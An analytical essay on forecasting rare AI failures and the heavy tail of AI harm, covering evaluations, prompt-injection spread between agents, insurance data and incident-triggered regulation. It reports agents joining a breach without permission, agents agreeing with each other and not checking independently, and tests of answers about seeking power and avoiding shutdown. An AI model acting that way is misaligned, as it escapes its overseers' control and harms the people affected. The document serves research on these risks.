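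The line's forecasts were still wrong by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of 50. When the researchers forecast from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten. For forecasts of the highest probability, they reported an overall share of 72%. If that figure and the 1.7 cover the same forecasts, the other 28% were wrong by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. Most of these errors concerned tiny probabilities, so the average error in the probability itself was below 0.02.

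Most of these tests measured the chance that the model would write one fixed sentence, which takes little computation but misses other ways of giving the same information. A smaller test counted replies containing a telltale keyword, using 100 or 500 replies to each of 10,000 queries. The average error for the highest probability fell to 0.17 orders of magnitude. Three-quarters of the time, the forecasts correctly predicted whether any query would have more than a 50% chance of success.

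The researchers also tested behaviour that nobody was trying to provoke. They wrote 100,000 sets of instructions that gave a model a role, such as sales or medical assistant, then asked it multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding being switched off. The forecast of the highest chance of a bad answer was off by 0.05 on average. The error was 0.14 when no test instructions had made a bad answer more likely than not, which is when a developer most needs a forecast. That was only slightly better than the lognormal forecast, which was off by 0.18.

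Jones and colleagues suggest that forecasting for billions of queries would need only slightly more extrapolation, which seems optimistic. Going from 1,000 queries to a billion is six orders of magnitude, about twice the longest range they tested, and the trend would have to stay linear throughout.

### When the riskiest kind of query is missing

The forecast can fail over much shorter extrapolations. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, tested it on real messages to chatbots that a public dataset labels toxic. They measured the chance that a model's reply to each message would begin with an offensive word. The forecast of the highest chance was too low for all eleven models. In one example, chosen because the error was large, the forecast from 250 messages was about 60 times lower than the highest chance among 2,050 others.

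Random variation among the top few scores usually makes the forecast too high. The forecast is too low if the tail of the scores is heavier than exponential, in which case the line should curve upwards. It is also too low if the riskiest queries are so rare that the test set has none. Schwarzer and Niekum built an example of this last problem using a model instructed never to reveal a password. Only 0.32% of the prompts were specially optimised attacks. A test set of 44 prompts had about an 87% chance of containing none, while a simulated deployment of 891 prompts usually contained at least one. The ordinary prompts gave little information about the attacks.

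Schwarzer and Niekum trained the model to make the forecast more accurate. In the password test, the squared error fell by a factor of about 60, so the typical error fell by a factor of about 8. But a predictable model is not necessarily safe. In an early version, the squared error fell from 2.9 to 0.33 while the highest chance of leaking the password rose from 0.11 to over 0.5. Their main method therefore blocks training signals that would push a risk score up.

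Training against a measurement can also make it less useful, as happened with injury rates in industry. The score covered only the first word of the reply, so a model could have learned to leak the password later. Schwarzer and Niekum checked 8,064 longer replies from each model. The original model leaked the password in 388 of them, including 170 where the leak came only after the first word. The trained model leaked it in none. On the toxic messages, a gentler version of the training reduced the squared error only by a factor of about 3. The models they trained were small, so the results may not carry over to the most capable systems.

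### Asking the same question 10,000 times

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, measured the chance of a harmful reply more directly. They sent 313 harmful requests to five safety-trained models without trying to bypass the training. A sixth language model rated how harmful each reply was.

| Model | Requests with a harmful reply, one most likely reply each | Requests with at least one harmful reply in 10,000 |
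|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

These figures are reliable only if the judge is almost never wrong. If it mistakenly flagged one harmless reply in 10,000, about 63% of requests would appear to have a harmful reply even if the model never gave one. The judge's errors cannot explain all the results, because the models differ from one another, but some of the rarest "harmful" replies may be mistakes.

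The researchers used importance sampling, a standard method for estimating rare events, to avoid generating millions of replies. They altered each model's internal activity to make harmful replies common, then corrected for the change. If the altered model gives a particular harmful reply 1 time in 10 and the original would give it 1 time in 100,000, each occurrence counts as one ten-thousandth of a failure. The estimates matched those from 10,000 replies but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The method requires access to the model's internals, which only the developer has for most commercial systems.

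Small changes in wording greatly affected the chance of a harmful reply. The researchers had another model reword each request in 25 ways without changing its meaning. For one request, about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Phi-4's chance of a harmful reply was about 1 in a million in the original wording and 19% in the riskiest rewording. The probability measured for one wording is therefore a poor guide to how a model will respond to people who ask for the same thing differently.

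Angell and colleagues also used 30% of the reworded requests to forecast the worst case among the other 70%, and the forecasts agreed well with the actual results. This test was easy because they split the rewordings at random, so nearly every unseen request closely resembled one in the 30%, and the forecasts were not tested on new kinds of request.

### The failure rate depends on who is asking

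Any failure rate applies to a particular mix of prompts. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, demonstrated this with replies that run on for 20,000 tokens (words or parts of words) or repeat themselves endlessly. They built prompts from random strings of tokens and kept the 10% that gave the worst replies. They then varied those prompts, kept the worst 10% again, and repeated the process until enough replies crossed the failure threshold. Three rounds, using 3,700 replies, can reach failures with a probability of around 1 in 1,000 or below.

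When set to reason at length, GPT-5.4 reached 20,000 tokens in about 1 in 76 replies to these prompts, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in about 1 in 3,000. When the researchers drew the strings from a different model's vocabulary, estimates for the open models they tested changed by up to a factor of 100. They warn that none of the figures are estimates of how often the failure happens in ordinary use.

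*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, 2026) describes a test closer to ordinary use, in which a developer replays earlier real conversations with a new model before its release and later compares the resulting forecasts with what happens. OpenAI, which developed this approach, says that it suits risks above a certain frequency and that targeted tests are better for rare, severe ones. Realistic prompts give meaningful failure rates but seldom trigger the rarest failures, and the contrived prompts that do trigger them don't show how often they would occur in ordinary use.

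### Scoring how bad an error is

Most of these experiments measure how likely a failure is. Few measure how bad it would be.

| Study | What the score measures | Scale |
|---|---|---|
| Jones and colleagues | Chance of a specified harmful reply or bad choice | 0 to 1 |
| Schwarzer and Niekum | Chance of a leak or offensive word, or points lost in a simple game | 0 to 1, or points |
| Angell and colleagues | Chance of a reply that the judge rates at least 0.75 for harm | 0 to 1, with each reply either harmful or not |
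| Eshra and colleagues | Length or repetitiveness of a reply | Tokens, or 0 to 1 |
| Wang | How wrong a factual answer is | 0 to 4, in half-points |

In the single-author preprint *ERRORQUAKE*, Wang (2026) tested whether models with the same accuracy make equally bad mistakes. Wang put 10,000 factual questions to 21 open-weight models, and other language models graded the answers. A score of 1 means a minor slip, such as a wrong middle name; 2 means a substantive mistake; 3 means the central claim is wrong; and 4 means a confident invention, such as a law that does not exist.

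Wang then applied the Gutenberg–Richter law for earthquakes to the scores and estimated its slope for each model. At a slope of 1, errors become ten times rarer with each added point of severity, and a lower slope means a heavier tail. Of the 210 pairs of models, 85 had similar error rates but clearly different slopes when people's scores were used, and 31 did when only the language models' scores were used. The 31 is the safer figure, because the human study that the paper describes in detail covered only 519 answers from 15 models.

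The paper's leading example is weaker than it looks. DeepSeek-V3.2 and Ministral-14B both got 58.6% of the questions wrong, and their slopes of 0.66 and 1.12 suggest that DeepSeek has a much heavier tail. But each made about 4,260 errors per million questions with a score of at least 3, and DeepSeek made fewer with a score of at least 2.5 or 3.5. The slopes seem to differ because of the method for choosing the threshold. In the full data it selected 0.5 for DeepSeek and 2.5 for Ministral, so DeepSeek's slope describes all its errors and Ministral's describes only the worst. When Wang measured Ministral's slope from 0.5 as well, it was 0.53, slightly lower than DeepSeek's.

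Direct counts give better evidence for the general claim. Llama-3.1-8B got 61% of questions wrong and Qwen3-Next-80B got 59% wrong, but Llama made about 39 errors with a score of at least 3 in 4,000 questions, compared with about 13 for Qwen. The judges' mistakes could still explain some of this difference. In a manual check, a third of the scores of 2 were too high, and that share ranged from 15% to 55% across models.

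The slopes don't measure how much harm the worst errors do. An invented court case, for example, might do no harm or might lose someone a lawsuit. Unlike an earthquake's magnitude, the score is not the logarithm of a physical quantity, so its slope does not convert into a tail index. Wang acknowledges that a scale with a top score cannot show a heavy tail in the usual sense, and uses the term only for the shape of the curve within the scale. A plain power law was not the best fit for any model's scores.

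Wang also tried to predict severe errors on hard questions from the errors on easy ones. The prediction was too low for 17 of the 21 models and too high for none. The slopes were nearly the same, 0.92 on easy questions and 0.96 on hard ones, but the hard questions produced more errors at every level. If people start using a model for harder work, a forecast of serious errors based on its easier work could therefore be too low, even if the shape of the tail stays the same.

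### From a bad reply to harm

The main advantage of these experiments over incident records is control. A developer can send the same queries to a model before and after a fix to see whether the failure rate fell, whereas a drop in reported incidents could have other causes.

But every experiment forecasts a failure that someone thought to define. Jones and colleagues could forecast how often a model would choose to avoid being switched off because they had written questions about it. A forecast of the agents' scores in the evaluation that led to the Hugging Face breach would not have covered how the agents organised themselves. The language model experiments also mostly score single replies, but agents can do damage through a long series of actions that each look harmless.

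The forecasts assume that future queries resemble the test queries, but people trying to misuse a model have an incentive to send different ones. Suppose one query in a million has a 1% chance of producing a harmful reply, and all others are safe. The forecast for a million independent queries would be 0.01 harmful replies. If someone found that query and posted it online, and 100,000 people each submitted it once, the expected number would be 1,000. Jones and colleagues studied only attackers who do not adapt, and they note that real attackers may.

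Even an exact count of bad replies would leave most of the harm unknown. Suppose a model gives usable instructions for a weapon 100 times in a billion uses, 1 in 1,000 of the people who receive them wants to use them, and 1 in 100 of those succeeds. The expected number of attacks is then 0.001. These experiments could narrow the uncertainty about how often the model gives such instructions, but the other two rates depend on people, materials and law enforcement, and the number of deaths per attack is also heavy-tailed.

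## Arguments and expert judgement about how large AI harms could be

Nobody can yet measure the tail of AI harm, so arguments that it is heavy rely mainly on mechanisms by which AI could cause damage. Some have already caused harm, mostly on a small scale. Others have only been demonstrated or theorized.

### One model behind thousands of products

Most companies that build AI products rent a language model from one of a few providers, so a change to one model reaches thousands of products at once. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, to make it more agreeable. According to Trout and colleagues, many users complained that it had become sycophantic, for example by reinforcing delusions, and OpenAI reversed the update a week later.

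Three providers supply the models for more than 80% of deployments, so a fault in one provider's models could reach about a quarter of all deployments. Trout and colleagues say it might reach fewer because each provider runs several families of models that fail in different ways, and most application developers keep a second provider as a backup. A backup works well if a model stops responding, but it does little if the model keeps giving plausible wrong answers, because nobody knows to switch.

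This is good evidence that AI losses can be correlated, but not that they follow a power law. A fault cannot reach more deployments than the provider has, so shared models would add a cluster of large events with a known maximum reach. The harm from those events would depend on what people had let AI control by then.

### Agents that act together

About 700 of OpenAI's agents joined the breach at Hugging Face, which showed that agents can cooperate without permission. Trout and colleagues collect smaller examples of groups going wrong. In one experiment, two agents received the same scam and each correctly judged it fake. But they agreed with each other instead of checking independently, and became overconfident about the safety of the system they oversaw. In early 2023, users coaxed Microsoft's Bing Chat into an "evil" persona and posted the results online. The chatbot then found those posts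 in web searches, which made the persona easier to bring out again.

None of these group failures lasted long or caused a catastrophic loss. The argument that they could relies on analogies such as the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when US share prices plunged within minutes as trading programs reacted to one another. Prices recovered most of the fall within the hour, and regulators later introduced automatic trading pauses for individual shares. The crash is evidence that automated systems can amplify a shock, but also that people can stop them. Direct evidence will probably remain scarce for a while. Trout and colleagues estimate that no more than 50 people in the world study failures of this kind full-time.

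### Attacks that spread by themselves

NotPetya showed that malicious software can spread through companies that nobody chose as targets. The equivalent for AI agents would be a malicious instruction, hidden in a web page or email, that makes any agent reading it pass it on. Researchers have demonstrated attacks like this, but according to Trout and colleagues, none has persisted or caused a major loss.

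The theoretical case for heavy-tailed AI harm is stronger than the evidence from incident records. Suppose each compromised agent sends the instruction that compromised it to 20 others chosen at random before someone cleans it up.

| Chance that an agent obeys each time it receives the instruction | New agents compromised by each one | Typical result |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 0.8 | The attack dies out after about 5 agents on average |
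| 6% | 1.2 | A one in three chance of spreading to about 30% of all agents |

A change of two percentage points separates a nuisance from a disaster, and a new model could easily cause such a change. Agents that run on the same model would also tend to obey the same instruction, so shared models add to this risk. But developers rebuild much of this software every few months, which gives an attacker less time to use any one weakness. This mechanism gives the best theoretical reason to expect a heavy tail, because cascades close to the critical point produce power laws, but nobody has measured how close real networks of agents are to that point.

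### Attackers who choose their targets

Attackers can look for the target where they would do the most damage, while accidents hit targets regardless of how much damage would result. This makes large losses from attacks more common, but it does not change the tail index, which measures how heavy the tail is. If the damage possible at each target follows a power law, an attacker who picks the most damaging of 100 targets is about 100 times as likely to cause a loss above any very high size as an accident that hits one of them at random.

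The evidence that AI helps attackers is strong. Trout and colleagues cite a November 2025 Anthropic report on Chinese state-backed hackers who used Claude against dozens of targets. According to the report, the model did 80% to 90% of the tactical work on its own. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. The company restricted access so that defenders could fix their systems first.

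The evidence that many attackers want the largest possible effect is weaker. A ransomware gang needs its victim to survive long enough to pay, and spies prefer to go unnoticed. Those who want the largest effect are mainly states at war and a small number of terrorists. Better tools may increase what these groups can do, but ordinary cybercrime is little evidence of how often they will attempt such attacks.

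### Thresholds and sudden jumps

Harm might also jump when some quantity crosses a critical value. Perrier (2025), in *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk*, models this with catastrophe theory, the mathematics of systems that change suddenly when conditions change gradually. A control parameter represents something such as computing power, autonomy or the strength of an attack. The AI system stays in a safe state and does no harm until this parameter, which varies at random, rises above the critical value. The system then jumps to a new state, and the harm depends on how far it has moved. Perrier concludes that harm in this model has a tail like a Pareto distribution.

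That conclusion depends on how harm behaves just past the threshold, and the paper makes two conflicting assumptions about this. The proof requires harm to grow without limit as the control parameter approaches the threshold from above. In the worked example, harm instead grows with the square root of the distance past the threshold, so it starts near zero and does not jump. The table shows what each assumption implies if harm is proportional to the distance the system moves.

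| Harm past the threshold | Distribution of the control parameter | Tail of the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Square root of the distance past it (worked example) | Exponential | Thinner than exponential |
| Square root of the distance past it (worked example) | Power law, index 1.5 | Power law, index 3 |
| One over the square root of the distance | Any smooth curve that covers the threshold | Power law, index 2 |
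| One over the distance | Any smooth curve that covers the threshold | Power law, index 1 |

In the worked example, the harm has a heavy tail only if the control parameter already has a sufficiently heavy one. Perrier in effect assumes this by suggesting that the parameter could grow very large. In the bottom two rows, ordinary randomness does produce a power law, but these cases imply that damage is greatest when a system is barely past the threshold and falls as it goes further, which is hard to believe if the parameter is computing power or autonomy.

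Perrier calls this a toy model, uses no data on AI, and leaves open what the control parameter would be in practice. The paper usefully describes one way a heavy tail could arise, but it gives no reason to expect any particular tail index. The spreading attack above is a better example of a threshold because its critical value, one new victim per compromised agent, has a clear meaning and researchers could try to measure it.

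### The case for smaller harms

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, makes the best-known case on the other side. It argues that AI, like electricity and the internet, affects the world only when people adopt it. New abilities can appear in a laboratory within months, but organisations change slowly. Factories needed decades to benefit fully from electricity because owners had to redesign their buildings and reorganise work. Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to be slowest where mistakes are most dangerous. One of their examples is a sepsis-prediction tool that missed two-thirds of cases when hospitals used it.

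Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that people would not give an AI system control over something important until it had worked reliably on less important tasks. Even then, they say, operators can monitor it, limit its access and build in a way to shut it down. Against misuse, they put more trust in defences outside the model. A request for a persuasive email doesn't show whether it is for marketing or fraud, but an email provider can scan for fraud whoever wrote the message. Defenders can use AI too. Trout and colleagues report that Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, released 423 security fixes in April 2026 with the help of Mythos, compared with 258 in the whole of 2025.

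Business surveys partly support the argument about adoption. About 60% of business leaders said they had deliberately slowed their use of AI because they feared errors. But company spending on the most advanced AI grew by more than 300% in 2025, and only one in five businesses reported a mature system for governing autonomous agents. Many businesses are therefore cautious, but they may not be most cautious where the danger is greatest.

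A larger gap in the argument is that slow adoption limits the harm AI can do through tasks people hand over to it, but not the harm from an agent that breaks into a system nobody gave it. The agents that attacked Hugging Face came from a test rather than from use in a hospital or a power station. Response can also be too slow. Millions of computers had crashed by the time CrowdStrike withdrew its faulty update, 78 minutes after releasing it.

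Normal technologies can also cause heavy-tailed harm, as the Banqiao dam failure showed. Narayanan and Kapoor give good reasons to expect that exposure will grow slowly and that the upper limit on harm will be lower, especially in regulated industries. Even so, the largest events below that limit could be much worse than ordinary ones.

### Disasters that come from a different process

A severe AI event may have little in common with today's incidents. Most recorded incidents involve things such as deepfakes, fraud and chatbot errors. If AI helped someone start a pandemic, the cause would be quite different. Someone who gave that a 2% chance before reading an incident database should still give it 2% afterwards, unless deepfakes would be more or less common in a world heading for such a pandemic.

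This is a sound objection to extrapolating from incident records, but it does not make disaster less likely. Suppose ordinary AI incidents cost $1 billion a year, and a separate process has a 1% chance each year of causing a $1 trillion disaster. The disaster would account for about 91% of the expected cost, yet about 95% of five-year incident records would not include one.

An incident can still change the estimated probability of a disaster if it tests a safeguard that would also have to fail for the disaster to happen, such as the isolation of agents from the internet. Years without a disaster are also evidence, but they rule out very little when use of the technology is growing quickly.

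### What 272 experts expect

Experts can consider arguments like these directly. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* describes a late 2025 survey of 272 AI specialists on how severe the harm from 24 risks would be by 2030. The survey used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. For each risk they knew about, the experts divided 100 points among five levels of severity. MIT FutureTech, which ran the survey, defined each level for ten kinds of harm, including these two.

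| Level | Deaths | Financial loss |
|---|---|---|
| Negligible | None | Under $10,000 |
| Minor | None | $10,000 to $1 million |
| Substantial | 1 to 99 | $1 million to $100 million |
| Severe | Up to 1 million | $100 million to $10 billion |
| Catastrophic | Over 1 million | $100 billion or more |

The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm within five years if organisations and governments took no new measures. Dangerous capabilities, such as hacking or weapons design that could lead to mass harm, had the highest average estimate, at 21.5%. Assuming practical, cost-effective measures, the experts still put five risks above 10% and all 24 above 5%.

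These numbers are high, but there are several reasons to discount them. An expert with no opinion who spread the points evenly would give 20% to every level, including catastrophe, and the highest average is close to that. People who divide points among listed options also tend to lean towards equal shares. Experts who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may worry more than their colleagues, and specialists often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than people with good forecasting records do.

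A 10% chance of catastrophe also covers outcomes that don't involve a million deaths, because the experts were to use the most severe level that any kind of harm reached, and a "global breakdown of truth and trust" would count. Some of the risks, such as growing inequality, build up over years without any single event. The researchers also didn't ask for the chance of at least one catastrophe. If 18 risks each had an independent 10% chance, that figure would be 85%, but it could be not much above 20% if the same events would cause most of them.

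The survey gives an even looser estimate of how heavy the tail is. Suppose one risk causes only financial losses, each from a single event, and losses above $1 million follow a power law. The tail index that gives a 10% chance of at least one loss above $100 billion then depends on how many losses there are.

| Losses above $1 million in five years | Tail index that gives a 10% chance of one above $100 billion |
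|---|---|
| 10 | 0.4 |
| 100 | 0.6 |
| 1,000 | 0.8 |
| 10,000 | 1.0 |
| 100,000 | 1.2 |

The same expert judgement is consistent with both a tail heavier than that of wars and a tail with a finite mean. An expert might also be thinking of a process separate from the one that produces recorded incidents, in which case no tail index would describe the judgement.

Forecasting tournaments have given much lower probabilities, between 0.01% and 0.35% by 2030, but for AI catastrophes that kill at least 800 million people. These may be consistent with the 10% estimate. If an event that kills a million people had a 10% chance, a power law with an index between 0.5 and 1.0 would give roughly the tournament probabilities for 800 million deaths. The comparison is rough because the 10% covers other kinds of harm and different people made the estimates.

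### What insurers have seen and done

Insurers have a reason to judge the tail carefully because they lose money if they get it wrong. Trout and colleagues built indexes of AI incidents and AI use for 2023 to 2025. Each year, incidents roughly doubled while use grew about 4.5-fold, so incidents per unit of use fell by about 80% in two years. They say the data are too noisy and cover too short a period to support strong conclusions, and the incident index combines very different kinds of event.

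If the fall is real, it shows only that incidents became less frequent relative to use. Use grew about twentyfold in those two years, so the number of incidents still roughly quadrupled. More incidents make a larger worst case likely, even if the severity distribution stays the same. Quadrupling the number of incidents typically makes the worst one about four times as large if the tail index is 1, and about 16 times as large if it is 0.5.

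Trout and colleagues also describe a rise in the worst losses, which they read as a sign of thickening tails. In 2022 Air Canada's chatbot invented a refund policy, which led to a dispute over a few hundred dollars. In 2025 a solar company in Minnesota sued Google, alleging that false claims in its AI search results had cost it contracts worth tens of millions. A growing number of incidents alone would not explain a difference that large. But these cases are hand-picked, and a claim in a lawsuit is not a measured loss. They also leave out earlier AI systems that killed people, such as the Uber test car that struck a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018.

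Trout and colleagues claim only that losses could become heavy-tailed if insurers and developers make little effort to control the largest ones. The lead author works for a company that underwrites AI risk, and that company has a commercial interest in the report's case for insurance.

Insurers have been reducing their exposure to AI. The Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy wording in the United States, filed optional clauses that let insurers exclude generative AI from general liability policies starting in January 2026. W. R. Berkley, Cincinnati Financial and Philadelphia Insurance filed their own exclusions. US regulators have approved more than 80% of the forms they received.

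These exclusions are weak evidence of a heavy tail, because insurers would have good reason to exclude an unpriced risk with growing litigation even if its tail were thin. As of March 2026, over 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents was in policies that did not mention AI, so insurers were covering a risk they had never priced. US consumers filed about 800 AI lawsuits in 2025, 140% more than in 2024.

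Some insurers that sell policies specifically for AI exclude losses caused by a failure at the company that supplies the model, which suggests that they worry about many customers claiming at once. They also cap what they pay, currently at $50 million or less. A cap makes an insurer much less sensitive to the tail, so it can sell cover without knowing how heavy the tail is. If losses start at $1 million and follow a power law, the part of each loss above $50 million accounts for 9% of the expected total at a tail index of 1.5 and 61% at an index of 1.1.

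People's reactions to a disaster could also increase the harm. Trout and colleagues outline a scenario, rather than a forecast, in which an AI disaster with about $100 billion of direct damage could cost the United States several trillion dollars in lost output if insurers withdrew cover and businesses stopped using AI. By their own figures, the attacks of 11 September 2001 caused about $56 billion in direct losses and $150 billion in total, less than three times the direct losses. A total of 20 or more times the direct damage would require a much stronger reaction, which might happen because so much investment now depends on AI.

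Insurers have made good judgements about the risk of a new technology without a long record. In the 1970s, nuclear insurers put the frequency of serious reactor accidents at about 1 in 400 reactor-years, and Trout and colleagues cite a later study that found this to be the right order of magnitude. The estimate in WASH-1400 was 1 in 20,000. But the insurers were judging how often accidents would happen. They never had to risk their own money on how bad the worst accident could be, because under a 1957 law the US government covered damage beyond the coverage private insurers offered.

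## What heavy tails imply for rules triggered by incidents

An insurer can cap what it pays, but a government has to deal with whatever damage is left. It therefore has to decide what to do about AI catastrophes before anyone can measure how likely they are. Some researchers want governments to delay major rules until the evidence is stronger, while others warn that the evidence could arrive too late.

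### The case for building up evidence first

In September 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a bill meant to prevent AI catastrophes, and asked three academics to lead a study of what the state should do instead. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) presents the study's conclusions.

Rules written early can target the wrong thing. SB 1047 covered models mainly based on how much computing power developers used to train them. Bommasani and colleagues note that within months, much of the progress was coming from computing power that models use while they run. *A Path for Science and Evidence based AI Policy* (2024) warns that major legislation passed without a clear understanding of the risks may do more harm than good. It recommends a high standard of evidence for policies that are hard to reverse.

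Reporting can supply that evidence. Bommasani and colleagues recommend a system like those for vaccine side effects and aircraft incidents. Regulators would define a reportable event by its result, such as a death or a financial loss, which could reveal causes nobody had predicted. The system would burden companies only when something went wrong. Regulators would start with a narrow definition, because important reports tend to get overlooked in systems that collect everything, and widen it as they learned.

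This case allows governments to act before a disaster. Bommasani and colleagues count simulations, safety tests and historical comparisons as evidence, and point out that nobody needs to see a nuclear weapon explode to predict the damage. They also say that if the people who fear the most extreme risks are right, failing to act now would be extremely harmful.

The argument for rules triggered by incidents is stronger for frequent, recoverable harms than for a harm that might happen only once. Fraud and deepfakes produce many cases each year, and a regulator that responds badly can try again.

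### When a good record comes before a disaster

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that major engineering failures often follow a long period in which everything worked. The space shuttle Challenger completed nine missions before it broke apart during launch in January 1986, killing all seven people on board.

The whole shuttle fleet had completed 24 flights by then. Under the usual rule for records without a disaster, 24 safe flights exclude only failure rates above about 1 in 8. Yet NASA's managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000, according to the physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the inquiry. Working engineers told him it was closer to 1 in 100. By the end of the programme in 2011, two of 135 flights had ended in disaster.

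Hot gas had damaged the rubber seals in the space shuttle's booster rockets on several flights before a failed seal destroyed Challenger, so the record did contain a warning. The disaster is good evidence against trusting a run of successes, but it doesn't show that a catastrophe is always the first useful evidence.

Casper and colleagues also argue that the available evidence is biased, because some harms are easier to measure than others and companies choose what to publish. They point out that five of the 17 people who wrote the 2024 article had industry ties that it did not disclose. Those ties are a reason to check the article's argument carefully, but they don't show that it is wrong.

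Casper and colleagues mainly propose separating rules about what developers may do from rules about how they must do it. A lack of evidence may justify delaying a ban on some use of AI, but it is a reason to hurry with rules that produce evidence, such as requirements to register powerful models, assess their risks, protect whistleblowers and report incidents. They list 15 such measures, many of which resemble what Bommasani and colleagues recommend.

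The two sides therefore disagree more about what to do if years of reports show nothing worse than moderate harm, and less about what to do now. If harm is heavy-tailed, such a record is the most likely result even when the risk of catastrophe is serious.

### The dismal theorem

The economist Martin Weitzman formalized this worry for climate change in what economists call the dismal theorem. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2008), he asks how much people should give up today to protect themselves against a future disaster of unknown size.

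Economists usually assume that an extra dollar is worth more to people who have less. In a common version, halving someone's consumption makes an extra dollar worth four times as much to them, and cutting it to a tenth makes the dollar worth 100 times as much. Economists value a guaranteed future dollar by multiplying its worth in each possible future by the probability of that future and adding the results.

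Suppose the logarithm of future consumption follows a bell curve whose width is known exactly. As disasters get worse, their probability falls much faster than the value of an extra dollar rises, so the total value, weighted by probability, is modest. But people have to estimate the width from limited data. An analyst who allows for every width consistent with the data gets Student's t distribution, whose wider tails follow a power law. The dollar's value then rises faster than the probability falls, and the total has no limit. More data makes the power law steeper, but no finite amount removes it.

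In the table's example, consumption usually ends up within about 25% of its expected level. The t distribution has four degrees of freedom, roughly what an analyst would use after five observations.

| Consumption falls to | Worth of an extra dollar, compared with today | Chance if the width is known | Chance if it is estimated | Minimum added to the total, if estimated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A tenth or less | 100 times | 1 in 10^23 | 1 in 3,600 | 0.03 |
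| A hundredth or less | 10,000 times | 1 in 10^88 | 1 in 54,000 | 0.18 |
| A thousandth or less | 1 million times | 1 in 10^197 | 1 in 270,000 | 3.7 |
| A ten-thousandth or less | 100 million times | 1 in 10^349 | 1 in 860,000 | 117 |

Ordinary futures add about 1 to the total, less than the last row alone. Weitzman makes the total finite by limiting how bad the worst case can be, based on the value people place on their lives. The answer then depends mostly on that limit. Weitzman concludes that uncertainty about extreme outcomes can easily outweigh discounting, which gives less weight to distant harms.

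### Nordhaus's reply

Nordhaus (2010), another climate economist, answered that the theorem holds only if the probability of ruin falls slowly enough and people are so averse to risk that the value of an extra dollar rises without limit as consumption approaches zero. If an extra dollar were never worth more than 10,000 times its value today, for example, all outcomes below a hundredth of normal consumption would together add only 0.18 to the total.

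Nordhaus has also objected that the theorem would justify unlimited spending to reduce any risk with a tiny chance of ending civilisation, including asteroid strikes. No society spends that way, and none could afford to for several risks at once.

Weitzman (2011) replied that he was far more committed to the simple ideas behind his approach than to the mathematics. Nordhaus's objections are good reasons not to use the theorem to set a budget, but they do not refute Weitzman's simpler point that the value of precaution can depend mainly on a worst case that past data do not reveal. For AI, more reports of moderate incidents would do little to show how much precaution is worth.

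### The costs of precaution

Precaution can also cause serious harm. After Fukushima, Germany decided to close all its nuclear plants by 2022. The economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschênes and Akshaya Jha estimated that the closures caused about 1,100 extra deaths a year, mostly from air pollution by coal plants that replaced much of the lost electricity.

The harm done by rules that slow research may be heavy-tailed too. Most inventions bring modest benefits and a few, such as vaccines, save millions of lives, so such a rule might do little harm for years and then a great deal in a pandemic. Suppose a rule cuts the yearly chance of an AI disaster that kills 10 million people from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000. It saves 5,000 lives a year on average. If it also delays medical tools that would save 500,000 lives in a pandemic, and such pandemics have a 1 in 50 chance of starting each year, the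 delay causes 10,000 deaths a year on average.

If the initial chance of disaster were 1 in 100 and the rule halved it in the same way, the rule would save 50,000 lives a year, five times as many as would be lost because of it. No incident record contains the numbers needed to tell which case applies. The dismal theorem does not help either, because it could assign an unlimited value to both sides.

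The burden a rule imposes helps in deciding whether to adopt it early. Requiring a developer to register a model or report a breach is unlikely to delay a vaccine, while banning a whole line of research might. This supports Casper and colleagues' case for adopting evidence-gathering rules early, but gives much less support for early bans.

### Setting the level of a harm trigger

A government can also commit in advance to acting once an incident causes a certain amount of harm. For example, it might impose strict rules after the first AI event that costs more than $1 billion. If losses follow a power law, the first event to cross that threshold could itself be a catastrophe.

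| Tail index | Chance that the first event above $1 billion exceeds $100 billion | Same chance with a $10 million trigger | Increase in the number of events that reach the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10% | 1% | 10 times |
| 1.0 | 1% | 0.01% | 100 times |
| 1.5 | 0.1% | 0.0001% | 1,000 times |

Lowering the trigger increases the number of warnings and reduces the chance that the first one is the catastrophe by the same factor. A low trigger causes little disruption if it only starts an investigation, but it would be very disruptive if it stopped every developer from training models.

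A low trigger does not protect against a disaster from a separate process, such as the release of a virus that someone made with AI's help.

### Triggers that do not wait for harm

A trigger can instead depend on an event that makes a disaster possible. For example, the World Health Organization's International Health Regulations require a country to report even a single case of smallpox, whether or not it spreads.

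Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, apply the same idea to AI. Three events would lead to immediate international escalation even if nobody was hurt: an AI system helps with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; someone takes a model's weights, the numbers that make it work; or the developer loses control of the system. They say early escalation makes sense when there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely if nobody acts, and no single organisation can see both the danger and its results. For example, a developer may know that its model explained how to make a weapon, but not whether anyone built one.

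They tried their full set of eight criteria on ten cases.

| Result | Cases |
|---|---|
| Escalate | 5, including a state-backed hacking campaign that used Claude |
| Alert other countries | 2, including an exposed database on Moltbook, a platform for AI agents |
| Discard | 3, including an alleged plot to use ricin, a poison |

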